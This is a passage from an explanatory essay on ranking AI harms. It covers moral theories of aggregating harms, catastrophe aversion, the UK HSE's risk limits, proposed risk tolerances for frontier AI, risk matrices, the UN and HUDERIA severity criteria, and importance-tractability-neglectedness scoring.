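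These measures would show how much people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back. Measuring recovery directly would help, for example by recording how long a claimant needs to overturn a wrong automated decision, or by switching a system off for a week to see whether staff can still do the work. Even with good measurements, people might not foresee a sudden large shock, and there are few past collapses to compare the measurements with.

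### Whether the view explains too much

If de Brito's pension error counts as a first step towards collapse, almost any harm could, and the accumulative view would not help rank harms. The view would also be hard to refute, because if no collapse came, its supporters could always say that the damage was still building.

To avoid this, Li and colleagues require anyone who alleges accumulative harm to specify a bad outcome and then examine how AI use is related to it. Showing that users have changed is not enough, since they may have become more confident or less lonely. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, treats deference to a chatbot similarly. Deference isn't disempowering in itself, but it can be if, for instance, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality.

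The claim that wrong refusals are weakening a social security system can meet this standard. If it is true, appeals should take longer and fewer people who qualify should apply, and researchers could check both. The claim that AI companions are eroding civilisation cannot meet it until someone says what is eroding and how to measure it. The standard separates harms that can be traced to societal damage from those where the link can only be imagined, though it doesn't show that the accumulative view is true.

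### Work that helps at more than one scale

If the accumulative view is right even in its weaker form, some work on individual and group harms also helps to prevent societal ones. The best candidates protect society's ability to notice and correct mistakes:

- employing caseworkers who can overturn automated decisions;
- giving independent auditors access to hiring data;
- keeping enough trained staff to run a service without its software;
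- using several different suppliers, so that one fault doesn't affect everyone.

Work on job losses is less certain to help prevent a societal collapse. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's argument to claim that declining shared prosperity could increase polarisation and eventually contribute to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to lost autonomy, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to come from society managing how AI spreads and making sure that people's needs are met. Helping people who lose their jobs is worthwhile anyway, but how much it would help prevent a collapse depends on links that nobody has measured.

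Other remedies do little beyond helping the victim, so the case for them has to rest on that help. De Brito's contact at the farm workers' confederation got her the pension without changing the app for anyone else. Removing a fake nude image may be urgent for the girl it shows, but it doesn't repair a shared institution. A more accurate hiring tool would wrongly reject fewer people, but employers who shared it would still make the same mistakes as one another.

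Work against decisive risks may also do little to stop small harms from accumulating. International controls on superintelligence would not shorten a benefits backlog or make officials more likely to question an algorithm. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI alongside a network of regulators that monitor separate sectors and share their findings.

The accumulative view gives the official, who can fund only one remedy, a stronger reason to hire Brazilian caseworkers, provided they can trace repeated errors to their source and have them fixed. If they can only resolve individual cases, they will help those claimants, but the app will keep making the same mistakes.

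## Weighing harm to many against grave harm to a few

An official who can fund only one remedy has to compare losses to different people. One method, which philosophers call aggregation, is to add the losses up, so that enough small ones can outweigh a large one.

For example, a company that runs a chatbot with 50 million users could add a safety check that would interrupt each user for about a minute a year and save one life a year by putting someone in touch with emergency services. The interruptions would be annoying but do no other harm. Each year they would total 50 million minutes, or about 95 years.

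### Adding everything up

Under full aggregation, the company should give each harm a weight, multiply it by the number of people who suffer it, and choose the option with the smaller total. If one death is as bad as 10 million interruptions, the check does more harm than good. If one death is as bad as a billion interruptions, the company should add the check, but would have to remove it if the chatbot grew past a billion users and the check still saved only one life.

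This approach gives everyone's interests the same weight. It also explains why a lifeboat crew who can reach only one of two wrecks should save five people rather than one. But it implies that enough trivial losses can outweigh any grave one. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a counterexample in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An accident has trapped a man in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him immediately only by cutting off a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks they should free him without waiting, however many people are watching.

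Curran (2025) describes a similar case in *Longtermism and aggregation*. A bystander can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make all the passengers late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop the train no matter how many passengers it carries.

Supporters of full aggregation can reply that societies often accept such trades. A higher speed limit leads to some deaths and saves millions of drivers a few minutes each, yet few people want to limit all cars to walking pace. The comparison is only partly fair, because drivers share both the danger and the benefit, whereas Jones suffers all the pain and gets none of the benefit. The view is also less harsh than it sounds. As Tomlin (2017) points out in *On Limited Aggregation*, someone can believe that enough headaches outweigh a death when deciding whom to help, and still believe that it is wrong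 to kill a person to prevent the headaches.

### Refusing to count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, takes the opposite view. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he writes, because however many people have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine as a result. Similarly, no chatbot user experiences 95 years of annoyance. On this view, the company should compare the death with each user's lost minute separately, and no single user's loss comes close, so it should add the check.

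That seems right, but Taurek also thinks that numbers do not matter in themselves when everyone stands to lose the same thing. If the lifeboat crew can save either five people or one, he would toss a coin, so that each person has an equal chance of rescue. Most people find this very hard to accept.

Taurek's view is also hard to make consistent. Suppose a rescuer can save Ann, Ben, or both Ben and Carla. For Taurek, saving Ann is neither better nor worse than saving Ben, or than saving Ben and Carla. If these were ordinary ties, saving Ben alone would be as good as saving both Ben and Carla, which is absurd, since Carla would die needlessly. A rescuer heading for Ben and Carla could even switch to Ann, and then to Ben alone, and Taurek's comparisons would rule out neither switch.

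*Don't Count on Taurek* treats inconsistent choices as a good reason to reject the view. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, is more sympathetic. He accepts that Taurek must give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But he thinks the view can survive if value depends on context or has several dimensions. Even if this rescues the theory, a health ministry choosing between two hospitals would still need a reason to save Carla.

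### Counting only comparable harms

Many people think the number of people harmed should matter in some cases but not in others. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements: it is better to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden than to save one from death, but better to save one from death than any number from a very minor harm. The usual explanation is that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be, in Scanlon's term, "relevant" to it. Under Frances Kamm's similar "Principle of Irrelevant Utilities", some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people have much more at stake.

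Voorhoeve's version, as Tomlin sets it out, has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. The right option satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

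To decide which claims are strong enough, Voorhoeve asks how much people may favour themselves. Curran turns this into a test of whether someone who could spare a stranger the greater harm by accepting the lesser one may refuse to do so. Nobody may refuse to give up a minute to save a life, so the chatbot users' annoyance doesn't count, and the company should add the check even if it has billions of users. A person may probably refuse to become paralysed to save a stranger's life, so paralysis counts against death.

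This fits most people's judgements about simple cases, but it can produce a circle. Give a death a weight of 50, a severe impairment 10 and a mild impairment 2. Suppose severe impairments are relevant to death, and mild ones are relevant to severe ones but not to death. Then:

- ten severe impairments (100) outweigh one death (50);
- a hundred mild impairments (200) outweigh ten severe ones (100);
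- one death outweighs a hundred mild impairments, because they don't count against it.

Whichever group a rescuer chooses, another group has a better case. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems this causes. Tomlin is less worried, because he sees no reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Even a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, can face a cycle like this, for example if one candidate for a prize would be furious to lose to a particular rival.

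Tomlin thinks the theory has a worse problem when a single group contains people with different harms. Suppose Group A is one dying person and Group B is ten people facing severe impairment. With the weights above, B wins by 100 to 50. Now add 30 people facing mild impairment to each group. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest claim in the other group, the new claims in A count, because mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but those in B don't, because it isn't relevant to death. A now wins by 110 to 100, although both groups have gained the same claims.

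The alternative is to compare every claim with the strongest one in either group. A rescuer would then choose 60 people facing mild impairment (total 120) over ten facing severe impairment (total 100). But if a dying person joined the 60, the mild impairments would stop counting and that group's total would fall to 50. The rescuer would abandon the group because someone in greater danger had joined it.

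In *The relevance view*, Mann defends partial aggregation against Tomlin's criticisms. Even if the defence works, the difficulty matters for AI because real groups are nearly always mixed. A faulty benefits system can make some people lose their homes and others wait an extra week. Partial aggregation gives a convincing answer about the chatbot, but it is not yet a method for ranking systems that cause such mixed harms. Many of the scoring schemes in use assume that harms add up.

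### Applying these views to shared interests

The choice of theory also affects how much weight a societal harm can have. Suppose a fabricated video would make four million voters slightly less confident in their elections, and the money needed to prevent this could instead restore one woman's only income. Under full aggregation, the four million small losses may well outweigh her large one, but under partial aggregation they probably don't count against it at all, because no voter could decently refuse to bear such a small loss to save a stranger from destitution.

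The answer changes if the video brings to power a government that jails its critics. The critics' losses are grave, so they count regardless of how they came about. Partial aggregation therefore supports prioritizing a societal harm mainly when it leads to grave harm for particular people, and gives little support when the harm is small for each person and spread across many.

But the test may undervalue shared interests. Most people would probably say that one voter should give up a vote to save a stranger's life, but hardly anyone would say that a country should give up elections to save one life. If that judgement is right, elections have value beyond each voter's separate claim to a vote, and a theory that compares people one at a time will underestimate that value.

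### Prospects beforehand and harms afterwards

The company knows that its safety check would save one user's life, but not whose. Suppose every user is equally likely to be that person. Without the check, each has a 1 in 50 million chance of dying, which many would gladly accept to avoid the interruption, since people take greater risks to save a minute when they run across a busy road. So no user has a strong complaint beforehand if the company leaves the check out. But one user will then die so that the others can each save a minute, and that user has the strongest possible complaint.

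Philosophers call these the *ex ante* and *ex post* perspectives. From the *ex ante* perspective, a decision-maker considers each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. From the *ex post* perspective, the decision-maker considers the people who will end up in certain positions, such as "the person who dies without the check", whoever that turns out to be.

*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) gives an example in which judging claims *ex ante* and *ex post* leads to different results. There are five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and one dose each would protect them. *Ex ante*, Bernard has a claim against almost certain death, while each of the others has a claim against a one-in-five chance of it, so Bernard's claim is by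 far the strongest. *Ex post*, one person dies whichever side gets the medicine, so the claims are equal.

If even very unlikely deaths counted in full *ex post*, almost nothing would be permissible. A new flight path over an island with one inhabitant creates a tiny chance that a plane will fall on them, and no amount of convenience to passengers could outweigh a death. Curran therefore weights each *ex post* claim by how much the decision changes the probability of the harm. This makes the islander's claim very small, so the flight path is permissible.

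### Curran's argument about catastrophic risk

Curran uses these distinctions to question longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Longtermists point out that the future could contain an enormous number of people. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Curran cites, very conservatively estimate at least 100 trillion. Even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects would then do a vast amount of good in expectation.

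To test this reasoning on a smaller scale, Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, with two options. He can pay for the treatment of ten patients who will otherwise die and will almost certainly live if he helps. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all. His donation would halve that risk, reducing it by 1 in 2 million. In expectation the research saves

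100,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 50 lives,

which is 40 more than the treatment. Under full aggregation, Arthur should fund the research.

*Ex ante*, each patient has a claim against almost certain death, and each citizen has a claim against a 1-in-2-million chance of it. If Arthur compares people one at a time, the patients' claims easily win. They also win under partial aggregation if such tiny risks are not relevant to near-certain death. Curran supports this with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a road. Harry would be wrong to refuse to help because of the very small chance that a car would hit him as he crossed.

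The *ex post* perspective seems to support the research better, because 50 deaths outweigh ten. But that reasoning works only if the citizens' risks are independent. Then about 100 citizens would die without the research and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the patients he was saving more people than he was leaving to die. In an AI catastrophe the risks are linked, so either nobody dies or 100 million people do, and no possible outcome has 50 deaths.

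Arthur's donation therefore has a 99.99995% chance of making no difference. Each of the 100 million possible deaths counts only one two-millionth as much as a certain death, and Curran thinks claims this weak are no more relevant *ex post* than they were *ex ante*. Whether someone who rejects full aggregation assesses claims *ex ante* or *ex post*, they should treat the patients.

The conclusion covers only reasons of beneficence, meaning reasons to do good for others, so Arthur might still fund the research for his own safety. Curran also grants that people who do not exist yet can have ordinary claims to help, so the argument doesn't depend on giving them a lower moral status. Many critics of longtermism dispute that such people can have these claims.

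### Replies to Curran

One objection is that Arthur's case starts with a very small risk, whereas the risks that worry longtermists may be large. Curran replies that the small *reduction* in risk weakens the claims, since people have little control over the far future whatever the initial risk. They have more control in some cases, such as when they leave money in trust. Curran also allows that a large initial risk might give future people extra priority because they can expect to be badly off.

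The reply is good for a single donor or for effects thousands of years away, but weaker for governments acting on AI in the next few decades. Suppose a treaty would cut everyone's risk of death from AI from 10% to 9%. Arguably, a person may refuse to take on a 1% risk of death to save a stranger. If so, the claims in favour of the treaty count, and there are billions of them. Curran's argument therefore shows that, for people who reject full aggregation, the priority of catastrophic AI risk depends on how much an intervention would change the risk, not that the priority should be low.

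Kacper Kowalczyk raised another objection, which Curran discusses. Arthur could first ask whether the harms are comparable, and then discount them for improbability. A citizen's death is comparable to a patient's, so all 100 million deaths would count, and together they would outweigh the ten. But the same order would ground the planes again, because the islander's death would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant before anyone considered how unlikely the death was.

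A third difficulty is how to group decisions. A government might run 1,000 separate safety programmes, each with a 1-in-500 chance of preventing a different disaster. Any one will probably achieve nothing. But if the chances are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one will succeed, and the expected number of disasters prevented is two. An official who applied Curran's reasoning to each programme separately might reject them all, yet could reasonably expect to save lives by approving the whole set. It seems wrong that approval should depend on how the government divides its budget.

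Curran acknowledges that some readers will take the argument as evidence against restrictions on aggregation, because the same reasoning seems to rule out much ordinary protection against natural disasters. Curran still finds it plausible both that the bystander must stop the train and that people may work on catastrophic risks, but suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently allow both.

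### Equal risks can mean larger disasters

Even people who agree on the expected number of deaths may care how the deaths are distributed. Some think risk should fall on everyone equally, and others think society should take special care to avoid a large disaster. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) shows that these two aims conflict. The conflict is easiest to see with two people, Ann and Ben.

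Suppose one policy would certainly kill Ann and leave Ben safe, while a second would give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Under the second policy, there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that both live. The expected number of deaths is one under either policy, but only the second could kill both people.

Now let the first death have a badness of 1, and let two deaths together have a badness of *D*. The average badness of the equal risks is

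(0.25 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × *D*) = 0.5 + 0.25*D*.

Anyone who prefers the equal risks must think that this is less than 1, the badness of Ann's certain death. That is true only if *D* is less than 2, meaning that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Someone with a special aversion to catastrophe thinks *D* is more than 2. Keeney proves more generally that if a measure of badness depends only on the number of deaths and favours equal risks, it must also favour gambling on that number.

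The last condition is important, because risks can be equal without being independent:

| Policy | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Chance of no deaths | Chance of one | Chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One of them dies, chosen by lot | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

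Choosing by lot which of Ann and Ben dies gives them equal risks with no chance of two deaths, so fairness and caution about disasters don't always conflict. But a measure based only on the number of deaths gives the lottery the same score as condemning Ann. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later separated the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the deaths that follow.

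The last row of the table most resembles an AI system that everybody uses, because one fault in such a system can harm many users at once, as with the shared hiring tool.

### Whether a large disaster is worse than its deaths

*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, published two years after Keeney's paper, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with an independent risk to everyone that also gave one expected death. In a population of 1,000, the independent risks would give about a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Most people preferred the certain loss of one life, a preference called aversion to catastrophe. If the unidentified victim is equally likely to be anyone, each person faces the same risk under both options. The result therefore shows that people disliked the chance of several deaths, but not that they would let one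 known person bear all the risk.

There are good reasons to fear a large disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. An accident that kills 1,000 people in one town may also destroy its hospital and leave too few adults to care for the children. A society that can cope with steady losses may not recover from many at once. And if a disaster killed everyone, it would also prevent all later generations from existing. But an analyst can list these further harms without treating the deaths themselves as worse because they happened together.

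Aversion to catastrophe is harder to defend once those further harms are counted. The thousandth victim of a disaster loses no more than the only victim of a car crash. Suppose the same money could prevent either ten separate deaths or one accident that would kill eight people. An official who chose to prevent the accident purely because its victims would die together would let two more people die.

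### How safety regulators set limits

Safety regulators have had to turn these disagreements into numbers. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from three kinds of standard, each with a weakness when used alone. An equity-based standard gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits to others, but it can lead to expensive protection against unrealistic worst cases. A utility-based standard compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, but it sets no upper limit on anyone's risk. A technology-based standard requires the best available controls, but it can ignore cost.

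HSE combines them by dividing risks into three regions. It normally rules out an activity whose risk is unacceptable, however great the benefits. It regards very small risks as broadly acceptable. In the tolerable region between them, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by taking further precautions unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The upper limit works much like a refusal to aggregate, since no total of small benefits can justify crossing it. Below that limit, costs and benefits are aggregated.

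For deaths, HSE's guideline figures are:

| Risk | Guideline per year |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death is unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
| A risk of death imposed on a member of the public is unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Anyone's risk of death is broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

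The first three concern individuals. HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was only 1 per 21,438 workers.

The last figure is needed because a site can satisfy the individual limits and still threaten a disaster. Imagine 5,000 people living beside a chemical plant that has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 of them at random. Each resident's annual risk is

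1/2,000 × 50/5,000 = 1 in 200,000,

which is well within the limit for the public. But the accident is two and a half times as likely as HSE's limit for 50 deaths allows. The opposite can also happen. A night guard with a 1-in-500 chance of dying at work is over the limit for workers, even if no possible accident could kill anyone else.

Engineers show the risk of multiple deaths with an FN-curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill *at least* N people against N. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, a 1-in-1,000 chance of one that kills ten and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills 100. Adding the chances of all accidents at or above each size gives about 1 in 90 for one or more deaths, 1 in 909 for ten or more and 1 in 10,000 for 100 or more. Only the largest accident would kill at least 50 people, so the chance of 50 or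 more deaths is also 1 in 10,000, which is within HSE's limit.

The slope of the limit on such a graph shows how averse a regulator is to catastrophe. If accidents that kill ten times as many people have to be ten times rarer, the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000, and the regulator gives each death roughly equal weight. If they have to be 100 times rarer, the limit is 1 in 500,000, and deaths in large accidents get more weight. HSE's limit is a single point, at 50 deaths, so it doesn't show which slope is right.

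The point itself came from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island in the Thames, where several industrial installations stood close together. After improvements, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE's practice has also been mixed. Its guidance on *COMAH Safety Reports*, which operators of major hazard sites must prepare, tells assessors to consider the possibility of many people "being killed in one go". But according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk.

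### Proposals to set such limits for AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts explicit limits of this kind, which the UK nuclear industry also has, with the practice of companies that develop the most advanced AI. These companies mostly set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, or judge "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. They choose different baselines, so their judgements are hard to compare. Looking only at marginal risk can also miss growth in the total. If ten companies release models one after another, and each adds 1% to the existing risk, every company can call its own contribution small, but the total risk will have grown by more than 10%.

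*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance because its framework relied on undefined terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk. The evaluation recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as the probability of a specified number of deaths or amount of economic damage. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, agrees that such thresholds link risk most directly to its effects on society, but says they are currently hard to implement.

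In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century. The article also reports technology executives' estimates of 10% to 25%, but these are for "catastrophic harm" and have no time period, so they don't directly support his calculation.

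The weak point is the estimate of the present risk, which can only be a judgement. Russell's limit is not especially strict. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk of it happening. HSE's individual limit for the public would therefore permit a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year, or an expected 800,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. If HSE's limit for 50 deaths were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be 1 in 800 billion, far stricter than Russell's. HSE never meant its criterion to apply to so many deaths, but the comparison shows that an individual limit alone is badly suited to a risk everybody shares.

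*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different problem. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite. The paper suggests that the ALARP principle eases this problem, because a developer can stop adding precautions once their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But that test also requires a finite value for the harm. No cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so a developer would have to keep adding precautions forever or never release the system. A limit on the probability of extinction, such as Russell's, avoids this problem because it does not require putting a value on extinction.

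In an NDTV interview at an AI summit in 2026, Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". Those consequences would have to include more than death. HSE's "societal risk" means many deaths in a single event, so a stolen election would not appear on an FN-curve unless people died in the unrest that followed.

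## Methods for ranking harms

HSE's limits define which risks of death a company may not impose, but an official can't use them to decide which of several harms to deal with first. Governments, companies and charities have various methods for deciding this, and these can rank the same harms in opposite orders.

An invented example shows how. An official has to rank three harms from AI:

- Chatbots cause 50 deaths a year.
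- Faulty hiring software unfairly screens out 200,000 job applicants a year.
- There is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10,000 people.

The attack's expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year, twice that of the chatbots, although in most years it would kill nobody. The unfair rejections have no obvious place on this scale, and people who think small harms to many can never add up to a death would refuse to put them on it.

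### The matrix of likelihood and impact

A risk matrix plots harms on a grid by likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend it to people who disagree about AI, because it would at least show where they disagree. They rate human extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, bias and discrimination as extremely high likelihood but lower impact, and the environmental effects of data centres as high likelihood and medium or low impact. They call these placements hypothetical and say a proper assessment would need extensive analysis.

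A risk's position on the grid leaves the choice of response open. Sætra and Danaher list four standard options: tolerate the risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. They add that transferring a risk can be a good option for a company but not for society.

Using a matrix requires deciding where each band begins and ends. The British government publishes a matrix in its National Risk Register, which covers 95 risks and linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The likelihood bands below are current, but the bands for deaths and costs come from an earlier edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023).

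| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood here means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster.

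A year with 50 deaths from chatbots is almost certain, so it scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The register scores several other kinds of impact, such as public outrage and disruption to services, but none of them obviously covers unfairness to job applicants. The official could put a monetary value on the rejections. If each costs the applicant £1,000 on average, the total is £200 million a year, which also scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact. The attack has about a 2% chance of happening within two years, so it scores 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

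The register plots the two scores but does not combine them. Many organisations multiply them, which gives 15 for each of the three harms, so the official still has no ranking.

### What goes wrong with matrices

The tie is an example of a fault that Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls "range compression", where a matrix can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. The top band for deaths in the British scale has no ceiling, so an attack that would kill 10 million people scores the same as one that would kill 10,000. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

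A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. On the British bands, a 10% chance of 300 deaths scores 4 × 4 = 16, and a 4% chance of 50,000 deaths scores 3 × 5 = 15. The expected number of deaths is 30 in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

The fault that matters most for AI arises when likely harms tend to be small and unlikely ones large. Cox says that matrices can then be "worse than useless" and lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose a simple matrix rates a risk "medium" if either its chance is above 50% or its loss is above £50 million, and "low" if neither is:

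| Risk | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of losing £5 million | Medium | £3.5 million |
| 5% chance of losing £70 million | Medium | £3.5 million |
| 40% chance of losing £35 million | Low | £14 million |

Anyone who dealt with the medium risks first would leave the largest until last. Sætra and Danaher's placements follow this pattern, with bias near one corner of the grid and extinction near the opposite one. A matrix is therefore likely to undervalue the harms between them.

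The scores depend on choices that the finished chart doesn't show. If the official counts each chatbot death as a separate event, the impact falls from 3 to 1. If the official counts five years of deaths as one event, the total is 250 and the impact rises to 4. Valuing a rejection at £100 or £10,000 instead of £1,000 would move the hiring harm to 2 or 4. People may also avoid the ends of a scale. This is called centring bias, and JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists it among the known defects of matrices.

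Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust or jobs, wouldn't get their own place on the chart because the register covers "acute" risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. The UK Government classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a different method. Officials must still show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the 2026 edition has a new entry for threats to democracy and potential interference.

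According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people praise risk matrices as the method of choice when they have little or no data. A matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion but a poor way to divide a budget. Sætra and Danaher's list of things to consider includes how much the control of a risk could be improved, which a chart with two axes cannot show.

### The UN criteria for severity

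The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to rank harms by how severe they are for the people affected, rather than for the company. Severity has three parts:

- "Scale" is how grave the harm is for each person. This is what gravity has meant so far, and has nothing to do with whether a harm is individual or societal.
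- "Scope" is the number of people affected, or reach.
- "Irremediable character" is how far it is impossible to put the victims back in a position at least as good as before.

A harm can count as severe on any one of these grounds alone. Companies that follow the Principles often call the rights at risk of the most severe harm their "salient" human rights issues. This meaning of "salient" is narrower than "deserving moral attention", because it covers only harms connected with the company's own business.

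A company lists the ways its activities and business relationships could harm people and judges each harm on the three criteria. If it can't deal with all the harms at once, it starts with the most severe and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. It still has to deal with the others later.

Likelihood matters less than in a matrix. According to a 2012 guide from the UN human rights office, severity is the main factor, although probability can help decide the order of work in some cases. A company can't put a possible death at the bottom of its list just because a minor harm is more likely.

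In the invented example, the attack ranks first because it would kill 10,000 people and death is irreversible. The chatbot deaths rank second because they are just as grave and irreversible, but there are fewer of them. The unfair rejections rank last even though they affect by far the most people, because losing a chance at a job is less grave than dying and an employer can sometimes reconsider an applicant. The Principles have no formula for combining the criteria, so someone could argue that the 200,000 unfair rejections should count for more, but it would be hard to argue that they outrank the deaths.

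Putting the three harms on one list is a little artificial. A chatbot company would consider the deaths and perhaps the attack, while a hiring software company or an employer would consider the rejections. The Principles were written to guide each company in addressing its own harms, not to help a government decide which industry to regulate first.

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, has adapted the approach for AI. In November 2024, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four parts: assessors first study the system and its setting to identify risks, and consult the people it could affect, then judge the risks by scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plan how to reduce them.

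Suppose an agency used HUDERIA before introducing an app like the one that rejected de Brito's pension claim. Wrongly refusing someone their only income is a grave harm. Tens of thousands of people could be at risk, and back payments would restore the money but not make up for months without enough food. The assessors could also record a harm to the rule of law, because people can appeal only through the system that made the mistake. Under the UN Principles, that harm would count mainly as a violation of each claimant's rights. HUDERIA therefore leaves more room for societal harms, but its users still have to decide how to weigh, for example, damage to the courts against damage to a claimant.

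### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Neither a matrix nor the UN criteria take account of what a remedy would achieve. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, popularised a method that does. It asks how large a problem is (importance), how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability) and how little effort already goes into it (neglectedness). The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a version by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which the good done by an extra pound is the product of three fractions:

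(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra pound)

The fractions measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The terms in the middle cancel out, leaving the good done per extra pound.

The official needs more figures to use the formula, and these are also invented. Suppose 2,000 unfair rejections are as bad as one death, so 200,000 rejections count as 100 deaths.

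| | Chatbot deaths | Unfair rejections | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per year, in deaths or equivalent | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Importance: harm avoided by solving 1% of the problem | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Current spending per year | £20 million | £10 million | £100 million |
| Neglectedness: increase from an extra £1 million | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Tractability: share of the problem solved by 1% more spending | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
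| Harm avoided by an extra £1 million | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |

The last row multiplies importance, neglectedness and tractability. For the chatbots, the product is 0.5 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so spending an extra £1 million every year would prevent one death every two years. The official should fund work on the hiring software first, the chatbots second and the attack last, which is the reverse of the order under the UN criteria.

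The result depends heavily on the invented figures. If only £5 million a year were spent on preventing the attack, an extra £1 million would be a 20% increase and would avoid two expected deaths, which would move the attack ahead of the chatbots. The hiring software's first place depends on how many rejections are counted as equal to one death. If that number were above 16,000, the software would fall below the chatbots. Someone who thinks that no number of rejections equals a death can still use the method to compare the attack and the chatbots, but not to rank all three harms.

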